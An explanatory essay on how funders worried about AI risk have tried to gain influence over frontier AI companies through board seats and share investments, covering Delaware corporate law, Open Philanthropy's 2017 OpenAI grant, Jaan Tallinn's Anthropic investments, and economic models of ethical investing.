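# Buying influence inside AI companies to reduce AI risk: board seats, investment and their limits

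## How a company is controlled and what can be bought

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI have funded frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These funders think that AI systems more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, and they hoped to make the companies more careful from the inside. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on these dangers, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave money to OpenAI in 2017 and got a seat on its board. Critics reply that the money speeds up the development the funders fear, and that the funders have less influence than it seems.

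Much of this dispute turns on company law: who in a company can decide what, and which of those powers money can obtain.

### The chain of control

In an American company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. Most startups incorporate in Delaware (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025), and Anthropic did too, so Delaware's rules are the most relevant here.

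Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board has authority over a corporation's business unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document, or charter) provides otherwise. Directors act by majority vote, so one director out of five can be outvoted. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors, with or without a reason, but shareholders have no right to manage the business day to day, according to the legal textbook Open Casebook. Some major transactions need shareholders' consent, but the board decides strategy and chooses executives, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own explanation of its rules.

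The decisions that matter most to a safety-minded funder are whether to hold back a finished model and how much to spend on safety research. The chief executive and other managers would ordinarily decide whether to release a model. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and it reviewed the effects of earlier releases before deciding on later ones. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, infer that management took part in that review, since the company's chief scientist belonged to the GPT-2 team. A board can also consider a release. Anthropic, in describing its own governance, gives whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of what its directors may weigh. Spending on safety research depends on the budget, which startup boards commonly approve, while managers decide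 how much staff and computing each team gets within it.

A shareholder is therefore two steps away from either decision. To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, shareholders would have to elect a majority of the board, and those directors would have to agree to stop it and then either get the chief executive to comply or find a new one. The directors need not agree, because they owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the corporation and not to whoever chose them. Contested elections are also costly and rare. Cihon, Schuett and Baum cite a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019, which together won 76 board seats.

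Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company and elects a majority of its directors. It also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and can only replace the directors who have that power.

### Why a minority of votes elects nobody

Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. A minority investor, who has too few votes to decide an election alone, can therefore be left without a seat. Suppose five seats are open and one investor holds 20 of the 100 shares. If the other shareholders vote together, their candidates get 80 votes each to the investor's 20 and take all five seats.

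A charter may instead allow cumulative voting. Each shareholder then gets votes equal to their shares multiplied by the number of seats being filled, and can cast them all for one candidate. The same investor can now give one candidate 100 votes. The other shareholders have 400 votes, or 80 each if split evenly among five candidates, so the investor is sure of a seat. In general, a shareholder needs slightly more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes to be certain of one seat out of *n*, or about 17% on a board of five. That is a very large stake for a philanthropist to acquire in a frontier developer, and it guarantees a seat only if the charter allows cumulative voting.

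Not every share carries a vote. Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* lets a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. Facebook and Google gave their founders shares with ten votes each to keep them in charge, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*. Anthropic went further in preparing for its 2026 stock market listing. A single share, held by a company that its seven co-founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the shares offered to the public together carry 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Another class, meant mainly for strategic business partners, generally has no vote, so a partner could invest billions and still have no say in the company's elections.

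### What money can buy

An investor with too few votes to win an election can still bargain for rights, and a donor can ask for some of the same ones. Some of these rights are much stronger than others.

| What the funder gets | What the holder can do | What the holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Vote on directors and on the matters that go to shareholders; gain if the company's value rises | Give managers orders, or win a vote alone with a minority |
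| Non-voting shares | Gain if the company's value rises | Vote in elections of directors |
| A designee director (the right to fill a board seat) | Choose someone who sees board papers, speaks and votes | Outvote the other directors, or oblige the designee to follow instructions |
| An observer seat | Send someone to board meetings who also sees the papers | Vote |
| Protective provisions | Veto the decisions on an agreed list, such as a sale of the company | Block anything off the list, or make the company do something |
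| Information rights | Receive the accounts, budgets or other reports that the contract names | Decide anything, or demand what the contract leaves out |
| An advisory post | Put a view to managers | Make anyone follow it |

Safety-minded funders have most prized the right to designate a director, and that seat can be quite secure. If the charter lets a class of shares elect its own director, only holders of that class can remove the director without cause, so the other shareholders cannot vote out a director just for being troublesome. The charter may also give one director more votes than another.

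An investor who appoints only one director can be outvoted. Hyde Park Venture Partners, an investment firm, owned about 15% of FairX, a startup that was building a futures exchange. It appointed one of FairX's three directors, and the other two were founders. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered to buy the company, Hyde Park's director opposed the sale and lost the vote, as Fan and Nguyen recount. Coinbase bought FairX for almost $280 million. With a veto over a sale, Hyde Park could have blocked the deal.

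Board seats are not allotted in proportion to money invested, which is one reason the strategy attracts philanthropists. Fan and Nguyen describe a cloud-security startup in which one investment firm put in $36.1 million and held 32%, while another put in $1.7 million and held 3%. Each had the right to appoint one of five directors. The startup then did badly and had to raise $8 million on harsh terms. The larger firm's holding fell to 14% and the smaller one's to less than 1%, while the new investors took 60% of the votes and control of the board. This is an extreme case of dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. Dilution also happens at companies that are doing well, and frontier developers raise money often. An investor who gets a seat cheaply in an early round therefore needs to know what protects it in the next one.

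Protective provisions cover only the actions they list. Venture investors write them to protect their money, so they usually list sales of the company and new shares that rank ahead of the investors' own. They do not usually list the release of a dangerous model, so a funder who wanted a veto over that would have to negotiate for it. Provisions with this name may also give less than a veto. The "protective provisions" that Anthropic gave its trust require the company to notify the trust of certain major actions but, as Anthropic describes them, do not let the trust block those actions.

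Advisers cannot overrule management, so they depend on its goodwill. Cihon, Schuett and Baum report two cases. The ethics board of Axon, which supplies technology to police forces, advised against selling them facial recognition, and management agreed. Google set up an external advisory council on AI and disbanded it soon afterwards amid an outcry over its membership.

### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

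A nonprofit has no shareholders, so there are no votes to buy. Delaware law lets a nonprofit's members elect its board, but many charities have no members other than the directors, so the board chooses its own successors. A donor can get a seat if the sitting directors agree. Later donors cannot dilute that seat and outside investors cannot vote the board out, but the donor has no shares to defend the seat with. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

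A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

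This is weaker than it sounds, because the directors owe the public no duty that a member of the public could enforce. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, so a fairly modest investor could bring such a lawsuit, whatever its chances. Anthropic concedes that this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. The practical gain for a funder is that a sympathetic director has more room to put safety ahead of profit, but the funder still has to get that director onto the board.

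### What the money is for

Discussions of these investments often conflate three aims: steering the company's decisions, learning what is going on inside it, and earning money to spend on safety elsewhere. Each aim requires different rights. To steer, a funder needs enough votes to win, a veto over the relevant decisions, or a chief executive who listens. An observer seat may be enough to learn how capable the next model is and how the company has tested it. A funder who only wants to earn money can hold non-voting shares, so it is odd to justify such a holding by its influence.

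These aims can also conflict. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a cost to shareholders. A funder who wins such a delay may lose money meant for safety research, which gives funders who count on that money a reason not to press for one. Inside knowledge creates a similar conflict, because Delaware law forbids directors to profit from the company's confidential information. Confidentiality will also usually prevent a director or observer from publishing anything alarming they learn.

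There are three main views on what a funder worried about AI risk should do. Some people favour taking a board seat or another formal role, because a few decisions at a few companies may matter enormously and someone who takes the danger seriously should be present for them. Others favour investing even without a seat, because they expect the companies to raise the money anyway and would rather have careful people hold the shares and collect the profits than indifferent ones. A third group would refuse both, because they think the funder's money and reputation would speed up a dangerous race and gain little influence that would survive a serious conflict.

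Part of this disagreement is about replaceability, the degree to which other investors would have supplied the same money. If they would have supplied all of it, investing does little harm, but the companies may have little reason to grant a safety-minded funder anything special in return. The rest is about whether funders have obtained rights over the decisions they care about, whether the law lets a director put safety before profit, and whether a director can do so in practice when staff and investors object. A charter might protect safety-minded control from later shareholders. Even then, a company that holds back a model may lose the market to a competitor.

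## The case for a seat on the board: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

People who favour taking a board seat can point to one large example. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. OpenAI, then a little over a year old, was a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy got no shares in return. The grant was for general support, which left OpenAI free to spend the money on any of its work.

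Karnofsky's role went beyond casting one vote on the board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit the office about once a week for staff meetings. He expected to push for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), close analysis of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with outside groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre it also funded.

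### Why Open Philanthropy wanted the seat

Open Philanthropy argued that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI (AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived sooner than expected, within 20 years or even less. It did not claim that this would happen, but if it did, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. A funder that had supported only such groups might then have no relationship with the people making the decisions.

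Open Philanthropy was looking for organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Few qualified, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI was the more plausible place for a donor to get a seat.

Open Philanthropy expected such organisations to be essential in several ways. Safety researchers would need somewhere to work close to the most advanced systems, especially if industry pulled ahead of universities. A leading laboratory could make safety research respectable and attract researchers who would otherwise avoid it. If transformative AI seemed imminent, these laboratories would also help shape the policy debate.

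Finally, Open Philanthropy thought it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship, which it could use in many situations, to a research project aimed at one scenario. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good on its own, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It was also willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

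This is a good argument, and it does not depend on Karnofsky winning votes. A director who attends every week can ask about a risk before anyone has committed to a plan, and can suggest a hire or a research project that nobody else had thought of. If that changed one important decision at a laboratory that later led the field, $30 million would look cheap. But the argument holds only if the relationship lasts until the important decisions arrive, or leaves something lasting behind, and if the money does not do much harm in the meantime. Open Philanthropy did not discuss in its published reasoning whether the grant might speed up AI development.

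### Advisers, housemates and a fiancée

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, who later worked at OpenAI.

These ties matter for the grant's reasoning as well as its propriety. Open Philanthropy said that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the basis of its technical advisers' views, but it did not say how much weight it gave to the two advisers who worked at OpenAI. It consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before making the grant, and it argued that existing friendships would make communication easier. That is plausible, since researchers will tell more to a director they already trust. But the same friendships made it harder for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI impartially, and he eventually lost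 the seat because of one of them.

### What is known of the result

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how closely Open Philanthropy agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the main risks. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

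Open Philanthropy's web page for the grant still had no such review in November 2025, more than five years after the three-year term ended. The organization may have reviewed the grant privately or published something elsewhere, but the public evidence about the seat comes mainly from later remarks by two people responsible for the decision.

One of them is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, asked how Open Philanthropy had used its influence. Moskovitz replied that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He said he was unsure what he could legally share and that it is generally hard to establish what difference any one director makes.

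Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that Open Philanthropy had benefited from taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought OpenAI was more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would probably have existed in its place. But he did not name any decision that his presence had changed.

So there is no public answer to the question of what concrete difference the seat made. OpenAI did alignment research in those years. Christiano led it and stayed until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). But he already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so his research is weak evidence that the seat achieved anything. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, and OpenAI later retreated from it. That retreat is weak evidence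 too, because Open Philanthropy says OpenAI had begun to publish more cautious statements before Karnofsky joined.

The easiest of the questions is whether OpenAI would remain a leading group, and Open Philanthropy's forecast on it was excellent. In 2017 few people would have predicted that a small nonprofit would lead the whole industry.

Open Philanthropy's agreement with OpenAI's leaders lasted less well. In 2017 it described them as "highly value-aligned" with itself. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that the senior scientist who left to form Anthropic first went to the board, with other researchers, to try to push out Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When that failed, they left. Karnofsky was one of about eight directors at the time. Some of the researchers who cared most about safety had evidently concluded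 that they could do more by starting a competitor than by working through OpenAI's board.

### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

Moskovitz said the chance that OpenAI's founding depended on the grant was effectively zero. He is surely right, because OpenAI had already existed since December 2015. The critics' better objection is that the money helped OpenAI move faster.

He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have brought forward its fundraising and the for-profit company it created in 2019. Alternatively, its other funders might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI development, and he doubted that it had sped it up.

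If the other funders would have made up the whole $30 million, the grant made little difference to OpenAI's pace. Moskovitz's preferred story is harder to assess. Delaying the for-profit company might have delayed the much larger sums that commercial investors later brought. But three more years of funding gave OpenAI's researchers time to get results, and good results attract commercial investors. The net effect could have gone either way, and nobody has published the internal budgets that might help settle it. Karnofsky conceded on the podcast that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He thought OpenAI's good effects might outweigh this but called the matter highly debatable.

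### Hoffman's objection: payment in endorsement

When the grant became public, some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain. OpenAI's backers had promised it $1 billion, so the $30 million grant was only 3% of its expected funds. Benjamin Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. If the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else in return for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support, which would mark OpenAI as a responsible project to people who worried about AI.

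By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that someone deciding where to put money a year later would take its size as an endorsement. They might even take it as a sign of consensus, since Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety groups, which had not spoken out about OpenAI. If OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him to talk.

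A reader replied that OpenAI's backers had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might be a much larger share of the cash it could spend. Later evidence supports this. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, a co-founder and the best-known early donor, gave $38 million. Open Philanthropy's grant was almost four-fifths of that.

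Hoffman answered that if the money was significant, Open Philanthropy had substantially expanded an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk. If it was not, then what OpenAI really received in exchange for the board seat was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

Moskovitz's recollections suggest a more ordinary explanation. He described Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined, and said young companies commonly give board seats to their major investors. On this account, OpenAI wanted Karnofsky involved and was not selling anything. In Open Philanthropy's own, slightly different history of the deal, OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger grant and the partnership. In either version, OpenAI does not seem to have been desperate for the money. That fits Hoffman's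 original premise quite well, but it fits less well with Moskovitz's own view that OpenAI would otherwise have had to raise funds sooner.

Hoffman was right that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI an endorsement. It praised OpenAI's leaders in an announcement that OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. But OpenAI may not have needed the endorsement. Another reader objected that it already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Open Philanthropy also hoped to benefit from OpenAI's prestige, because it wanted young researchers to see that a leading laboratory took safety seriously. Each side gave the other some credibility. Hoffman showed that the endorsement should count as part of what Open Philanthropy gave, but not that Open Philanthropy got the worse of the exchange.

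### Who inherits a bought seat

Karnofsky stayed on the board after the grant's three years of funding were due to end in 2020. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages, shows him in every annual filing from 2017 to 2021. The other directors therefore seem to have kept him on by choice, though OpenAI may have had private reasons to do so.

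The weight of his vote changed with the size of the board. He was one of six directors at the end of 2017, one of four after Musk left in February 2018, and one of eight by the end of 2020. Each added director diluted his vote, much as issuing new shares dilutes a shareholder's.

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, who was helping her brother start Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release, and Loeber could not find the exact date, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November. Helen Toner had joined the board on 8 September, so the two may have briefly served together.

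Toner was director of strategy at a policy research centre at Georgetown University and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, a 2024 Financial Times interview, recounts that Karnofsky was looking for a suitable replacement and invited her. She was a good choice if he wanted someone who shared his concerns. But OpenAI (2021) presented her appointment as its own decision and did not mention any funder having a right to the seat. The terms Open Philanthropy published in 2017 do not include such a right either.

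Loeber assumed that the seat was permanent and that Open Philanthropy had in effect bought Toner's place as well. One of his readers disagreed, writing that the deal had run for only three years, so Karnofsky could nominate a successor but not insist on one, and Toner could not pass the seat on either. The published terms fit the reader's account better, though they do not rule out a private agreement. Toner was probably a candidate whom a departing director recommended and the others accepted, rather than a designee director in the strict sense. When she lost her seat after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Open Philanthropy had no evident right to name anyone else.

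Some people who think the grant was reasonable see the failure to secure a lasting right to appoint a director as the real mistake. Open Philanthropy had based its case on what might happen over the next 20 years, but the arrangement had a stated term of three. The seat also became more valuable over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, in November 2022, after Karnofsky had left. Open Philanthropy's best chance to ask for a lasting right was in 2017, before it had handed over any money.

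Karnofsky's account suggests that Open Philanthropy may not have wanted a permanent seat. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the aim was to have a seat for a few years and help with governance at a crucial early time. A temporary seat makes sense if early decisions constrain later ones. We can't judge whether they did at OpenAI without knowing which of its rules Karnofsky shaped, and he has not said.

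OpenAI also probably would not have agreed to more. If Altman was as relaxed about Open Philanthropy's participation as Moskovitz remembers, he could have refused a permanent right and raised the money elsewhere, or done without it. By 2021 such a right would have looked very odd, because an organisation with close ties to Anthropic, a competitor, would have been choosing one of OpenAI's directors. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy and was married to one of Anthropic's founders. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. If the right had survived these conflicts of interest, someone independent would have had to exercise it.

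A secure seat would have carried only one vote, and it might not have brought much information. Open Philanthropy had hoped that close involvement would help it understand the field and react to events, but Toner testified in 2026 that she and the other directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Karnofsky was probably better informed than Toner because he visited weekly and had friends on the staff, but a contract guaranteeing a seat would not have given his successor those advantages.

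In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed one of those friends, Christiano, to its board and to its safety and security committee, which also oversees safety practice at the for-profit company. He is only an observer on the for-profit company's own board.

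## The case for investing in place of indifferent investors

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money it could not get back. Jaan Tallinn has instead bought shares in AI companies, which might earn him a profit as well as get the companies to listen to him. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he explains in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). By then he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, including DeepMind and Anthropic.

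He argues that well-known AI researchers raise money easily, so if a worried investor stays away, the founders will turn to a venture fund that wants fast growth. If the worried investor takes part, the company raises about the same amount, but one of its owners fears the technology and can tell the founders so. Unlike the venture fund, that owner will also give their profits to safety work.

### Tallinn's investments and his change of view

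Tallinn came to these fears in 2009, after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI might kill everyone. He became an early backer and a director of DeepMind, founded in 2010. He held only about 1% of it, far too little to decide anything by voting, and Google bought the company in 2014. His stated aim for such holdings is modest. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he told an Estonian newspaper he invests in AI companies so that he can be there and talk to people.

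He did not invest in OpenAI, but he offered to pay for safety research there and met regularly with Dario Amodei. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately. In 2021 he led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, its first large funding round, in which Dustin Moskovitz also invested. A lead investor usually commits early and negotiates the terms that the others accept.

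A lead investor can often get a board seat, but Tallinn argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's research institute and then moved to Open Philanthropy. He thought Muehlhauser would represent his worries well, and Muehlhauser joined the board. Tallinn was glad that the company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that founding another laboratory was also "proliferation", because more competition might speed everyone up.

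In April 2023 Tallinn said that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded, had just published an open letter asking the industry to pause its most advanced work for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that people who were worried in private were avoiding any public step to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its competitors and gave it credit for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train them.

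This was a judgment about his influence. Tallinn had access to the founders, but they did not do what he wanted in a case that mattered a great deal to him. Few shareholders could persuade a company to suspend its main business for six months, though, and his access may have changed smaller things that nobody has reported. The delay to Claude is weak evidence of his influence, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and could easily have decided on it without him.

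When Tallinn defended his investments again in a 2025 online discussion, he said little about influence. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thought that if he had declined, venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they had funded other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. He gives more away when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best. He was open to a better policy, but a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

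Most of the case now rests on replaceability and on how much good the returns can do.

### How much the company gains

Suppose an investor puts an amount *I* into a company, and other people would have supplied a fraction *r* of it if the investor had declined. The investment then adds only (1 − *r*)*I* to what the company would have had anyway. A $10 million investment adds $5 million if *r* is 0.5, but $500,000 if *r* is 0.95. The harm is ten times as large in the first case, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because nobody can observe the offers the founders would have received if the investor had declined.

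The model also omits some factors, including timing. If venture funds would have supplied the whole sum six months later, *r* is 1, but the investor has still let the company start hiring and buying computers up to six months earlier.

The effect of investing also depends on where the displaced money goes. A venture fund that finds no room in Anthropic's round may well invest in a different AI company. If a fraction *s* of the displaced money does this, AI companies as a group gain (1 − *r*)*I* + *srI*. With *r* at 0.95 and *s* at one half, a $10 million investment adds $500,000 to the company the investor chose and $4.75 million to its competitors. This estimate is too pessimistic if the competitors could already raise all they wanted, because they would then turn someone else away. But it should bother an investor who picked Anthropic for being more careful than the rest, because the more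 replaceable their money is, the more money the investment frees for less careful companies.

Replaceability also depends on whether we count one investor or many. Tallinn accepts as fair the criticism that an investor should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons the same way, and he pointed out that his own policy resembled Moskovitz's. Venture funds might have found it quite easy to replace any one of the cautious investors in the Series A, but harder to replace them all. *r* could then be 0.95 for each investor's own money but, say, 0.8 for the whole $124 million. In that case the group gave Anthropic about $25 million that it would not otherwise have had.

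As a lead investor, Tallinn may have affected more money than his own, because others often wait to see who is leading a round before they commit. The reply that people make up their own minds, and that Tallinn was therefore not responsible for what Moskovitz did, is usually right but less convincing in this case.

### Why replaceable money buys little

If founders can replace an investor's $10 million within a week, they have no reason to give that investor a veto over the release of models. If they can't replace it, they may agree to a lot, but then the money speeds the company up. An investor therefore can't easily claim both to have done no harm and to have had a strong bargaining position. The founders have little reason to heed a threat to withdraw at *r* = 0.95, while at *r* = 0.5 they should take it seriously, but the company then gets $5 million of additional money if the investor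 stays.

Tallinn's account of 2021 suggests that his attitude gave him some leverage even though his money was replaceable. He thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a higher valuation, but did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. If so, they gave up a higher valuation to get investors like him.

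This leverage was limited, though, because founders who choose patient investors already want room to be cautious. The investor mostly helps them do what they intended. This could be valuable later if other shareholders press for speed and the founders need allies, but it does not help when the founders disagree with the investor, as they did about the open letter.

### What finance economists say about ethical shareholders

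Economists have studied a similar choice for investors who dislike polluting companies. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen asked how much it hurts a company when ethical investors refuse to hold its shares. Other investors then have to hold more of them, and will do so only at a lower price. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors for their money. The size of the rise depends on how much wealth the ethical investors control, how much of the market they shun, and how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market.

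Most large companies' shares move together, so one is a good substitute for another, and other investors don't need much of a discount to buy what ethical investors sell. Using figures for the American stock market, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that existing ethical investors had changed the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To change it by a full percentage point, such investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth. They concluded that ethical investors should buy shares in the companies they object to and use their votes.

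This supports Tallinn's view of replaceability, but only for companies whose shares anyone can buy. A startup's funding round may have a dozen serious potential investors who watch one another closely, and losing the lead investor can delay the round for months. An investor's refusal could hurt a young AI company much more than an oil company. The estimate fits Anthropic after its stock market listing far better than Anthropic in 2021. The advice to buy shares and vote fits neither stage very well, because it assumes ethical shareholders could win votes. Since the listing, the founders have held just over half of the votes on general matters.

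Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022) are more optimistic about voting. In *Exit versus Voice* they compare leaving (selling the shares or boycotting the products) with staying and voting for change. In their model, each company can pay to become clean, and each investor gives some weight to other people's welfare. An investor with a small stake in many companies bears only a small share of the cost of cleaning up any one of them.

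Suppose a cleaner policy would cost a company $1 billion and spare other people $2 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. If she values the $1 billion net benefit to society at even 0.01% of that amount, it is worth $100,000 to her, so she votes for the policy. Voting therefore gives the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly about others, while selling their shares does so only if everyone cares a lot. If most shareholders are selfish, selling works better than voting, though it still generally falls short of the best result.

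Tallinn has far more money at stake than the shareholder in this example. According to CzechCrunch, Forbes estimates that his holding in Anthropic was worth $15.6 billion at the listing price, out of a fortune of a little over $20 billion. A decision that reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost him about $1.6 billion. He might still vote for it, but he would need to care much more than slightly about preventing harm. In the model, investors also know how much harm a policy prevents, whereas shareholders in an AI company disagree about whether the danger is real.

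In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp (2025) model a situation closer to Tallinn's. They assume that profit-seeking investors will supply as much money as anyone wants at the market rate, so *r* is effectively 1, and ask whether responsible investors can still change what a company does. In their model, an entrepreneur with limited funds chooses between a dirty technology and a clean, less profitable one. Responsible investors can accept a lower return and offer to finance clean production on better terms than the market would, which lets the entrepreneur produce more with the clean technology.

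This works only if the investors care about the harm the company would do without them. An investor who just wants to avoid owning anything dirty will stay away from the company and change nothing. The entrepreneur must also be able to commit to the clean technology.

For AI, the equivalent would be to overpay for shares in exchange for a binding promise of caution. It's doubtful that Tallinn overpaid, because he believes that venture capitalists might have paid more than he did. He may still have been willing to accept a poor return, since he did not expect Anthropic to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. The promise would also be hard to write, because although an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough to release.

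Buying caution this way has also become very expensive. If a cautious policy reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, compensating the shareholders would have cost around $5 to $6 million in 2021, and about $11 billion at the listing price. An investor who gives up returns also has less money to spend on safety elsewhere, so the approach Oehmke and Opp favour conflicts directly with investing to give.

### Whether early money is different

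In 2021 Anthropic had no product, and ChatGPT's release was more than a year away. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts Anthropic's Series A valuation at $623 million, while Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* cites an estimate of $461 million from the data company PitchBook. At either valuation, the $124 million invested bought a fifth of the company, give or take several percentage points.

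In November 2026 Anthropic's listing and a private sale of shares to other technology companies raised $107.3 billion for about a tenth of the company, more than 860 times as much as its 2021 round. A $10 million cheque would have supplied 8% of the 2021 round but less than a ten-thousandth of the money raised that November. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million and still sold them above its intended price range. If an investor worried about AI risk had stayed away, another buyer would have taken their shares. The same was probably true in May 2026, when the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026).

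It is much less clear whether other investors would have replaced Tallinn's money in 2021. He was well placed to know who else was interested, but he also has a motive to believe that his money made no difference. His view is more plausible because Amodei had been a leading figure in OpenAI's work on language models, and investors knew what such people could do.

The next round is some evidence against Tallinn's account. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, and the lead investor was Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he was making money to give it away. Tallinn also invested again. So people who were worried about AI, or said they were, led Anthropic's first two large rounds. The founders may simply have preferred them, as Tallinn's account suggests, or ordinary investors may not have been offering as much. Google had invested $300 million by early 2023,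 so any shortage of ordinary investment lasted about two years at most, though that is a long time for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Most of the 2021 money was probably replaceable, but this is much less certain than it is for money invested now. Early investors also had more bargaining power because they could help decide who sat on the first board. Someone who invested in 2021 can reasonably claim some influence but can't be confident of having done no harm, whereas someone who bought shares in November 2026 can be confident that they had no influence and that providing capital did almost no harm.

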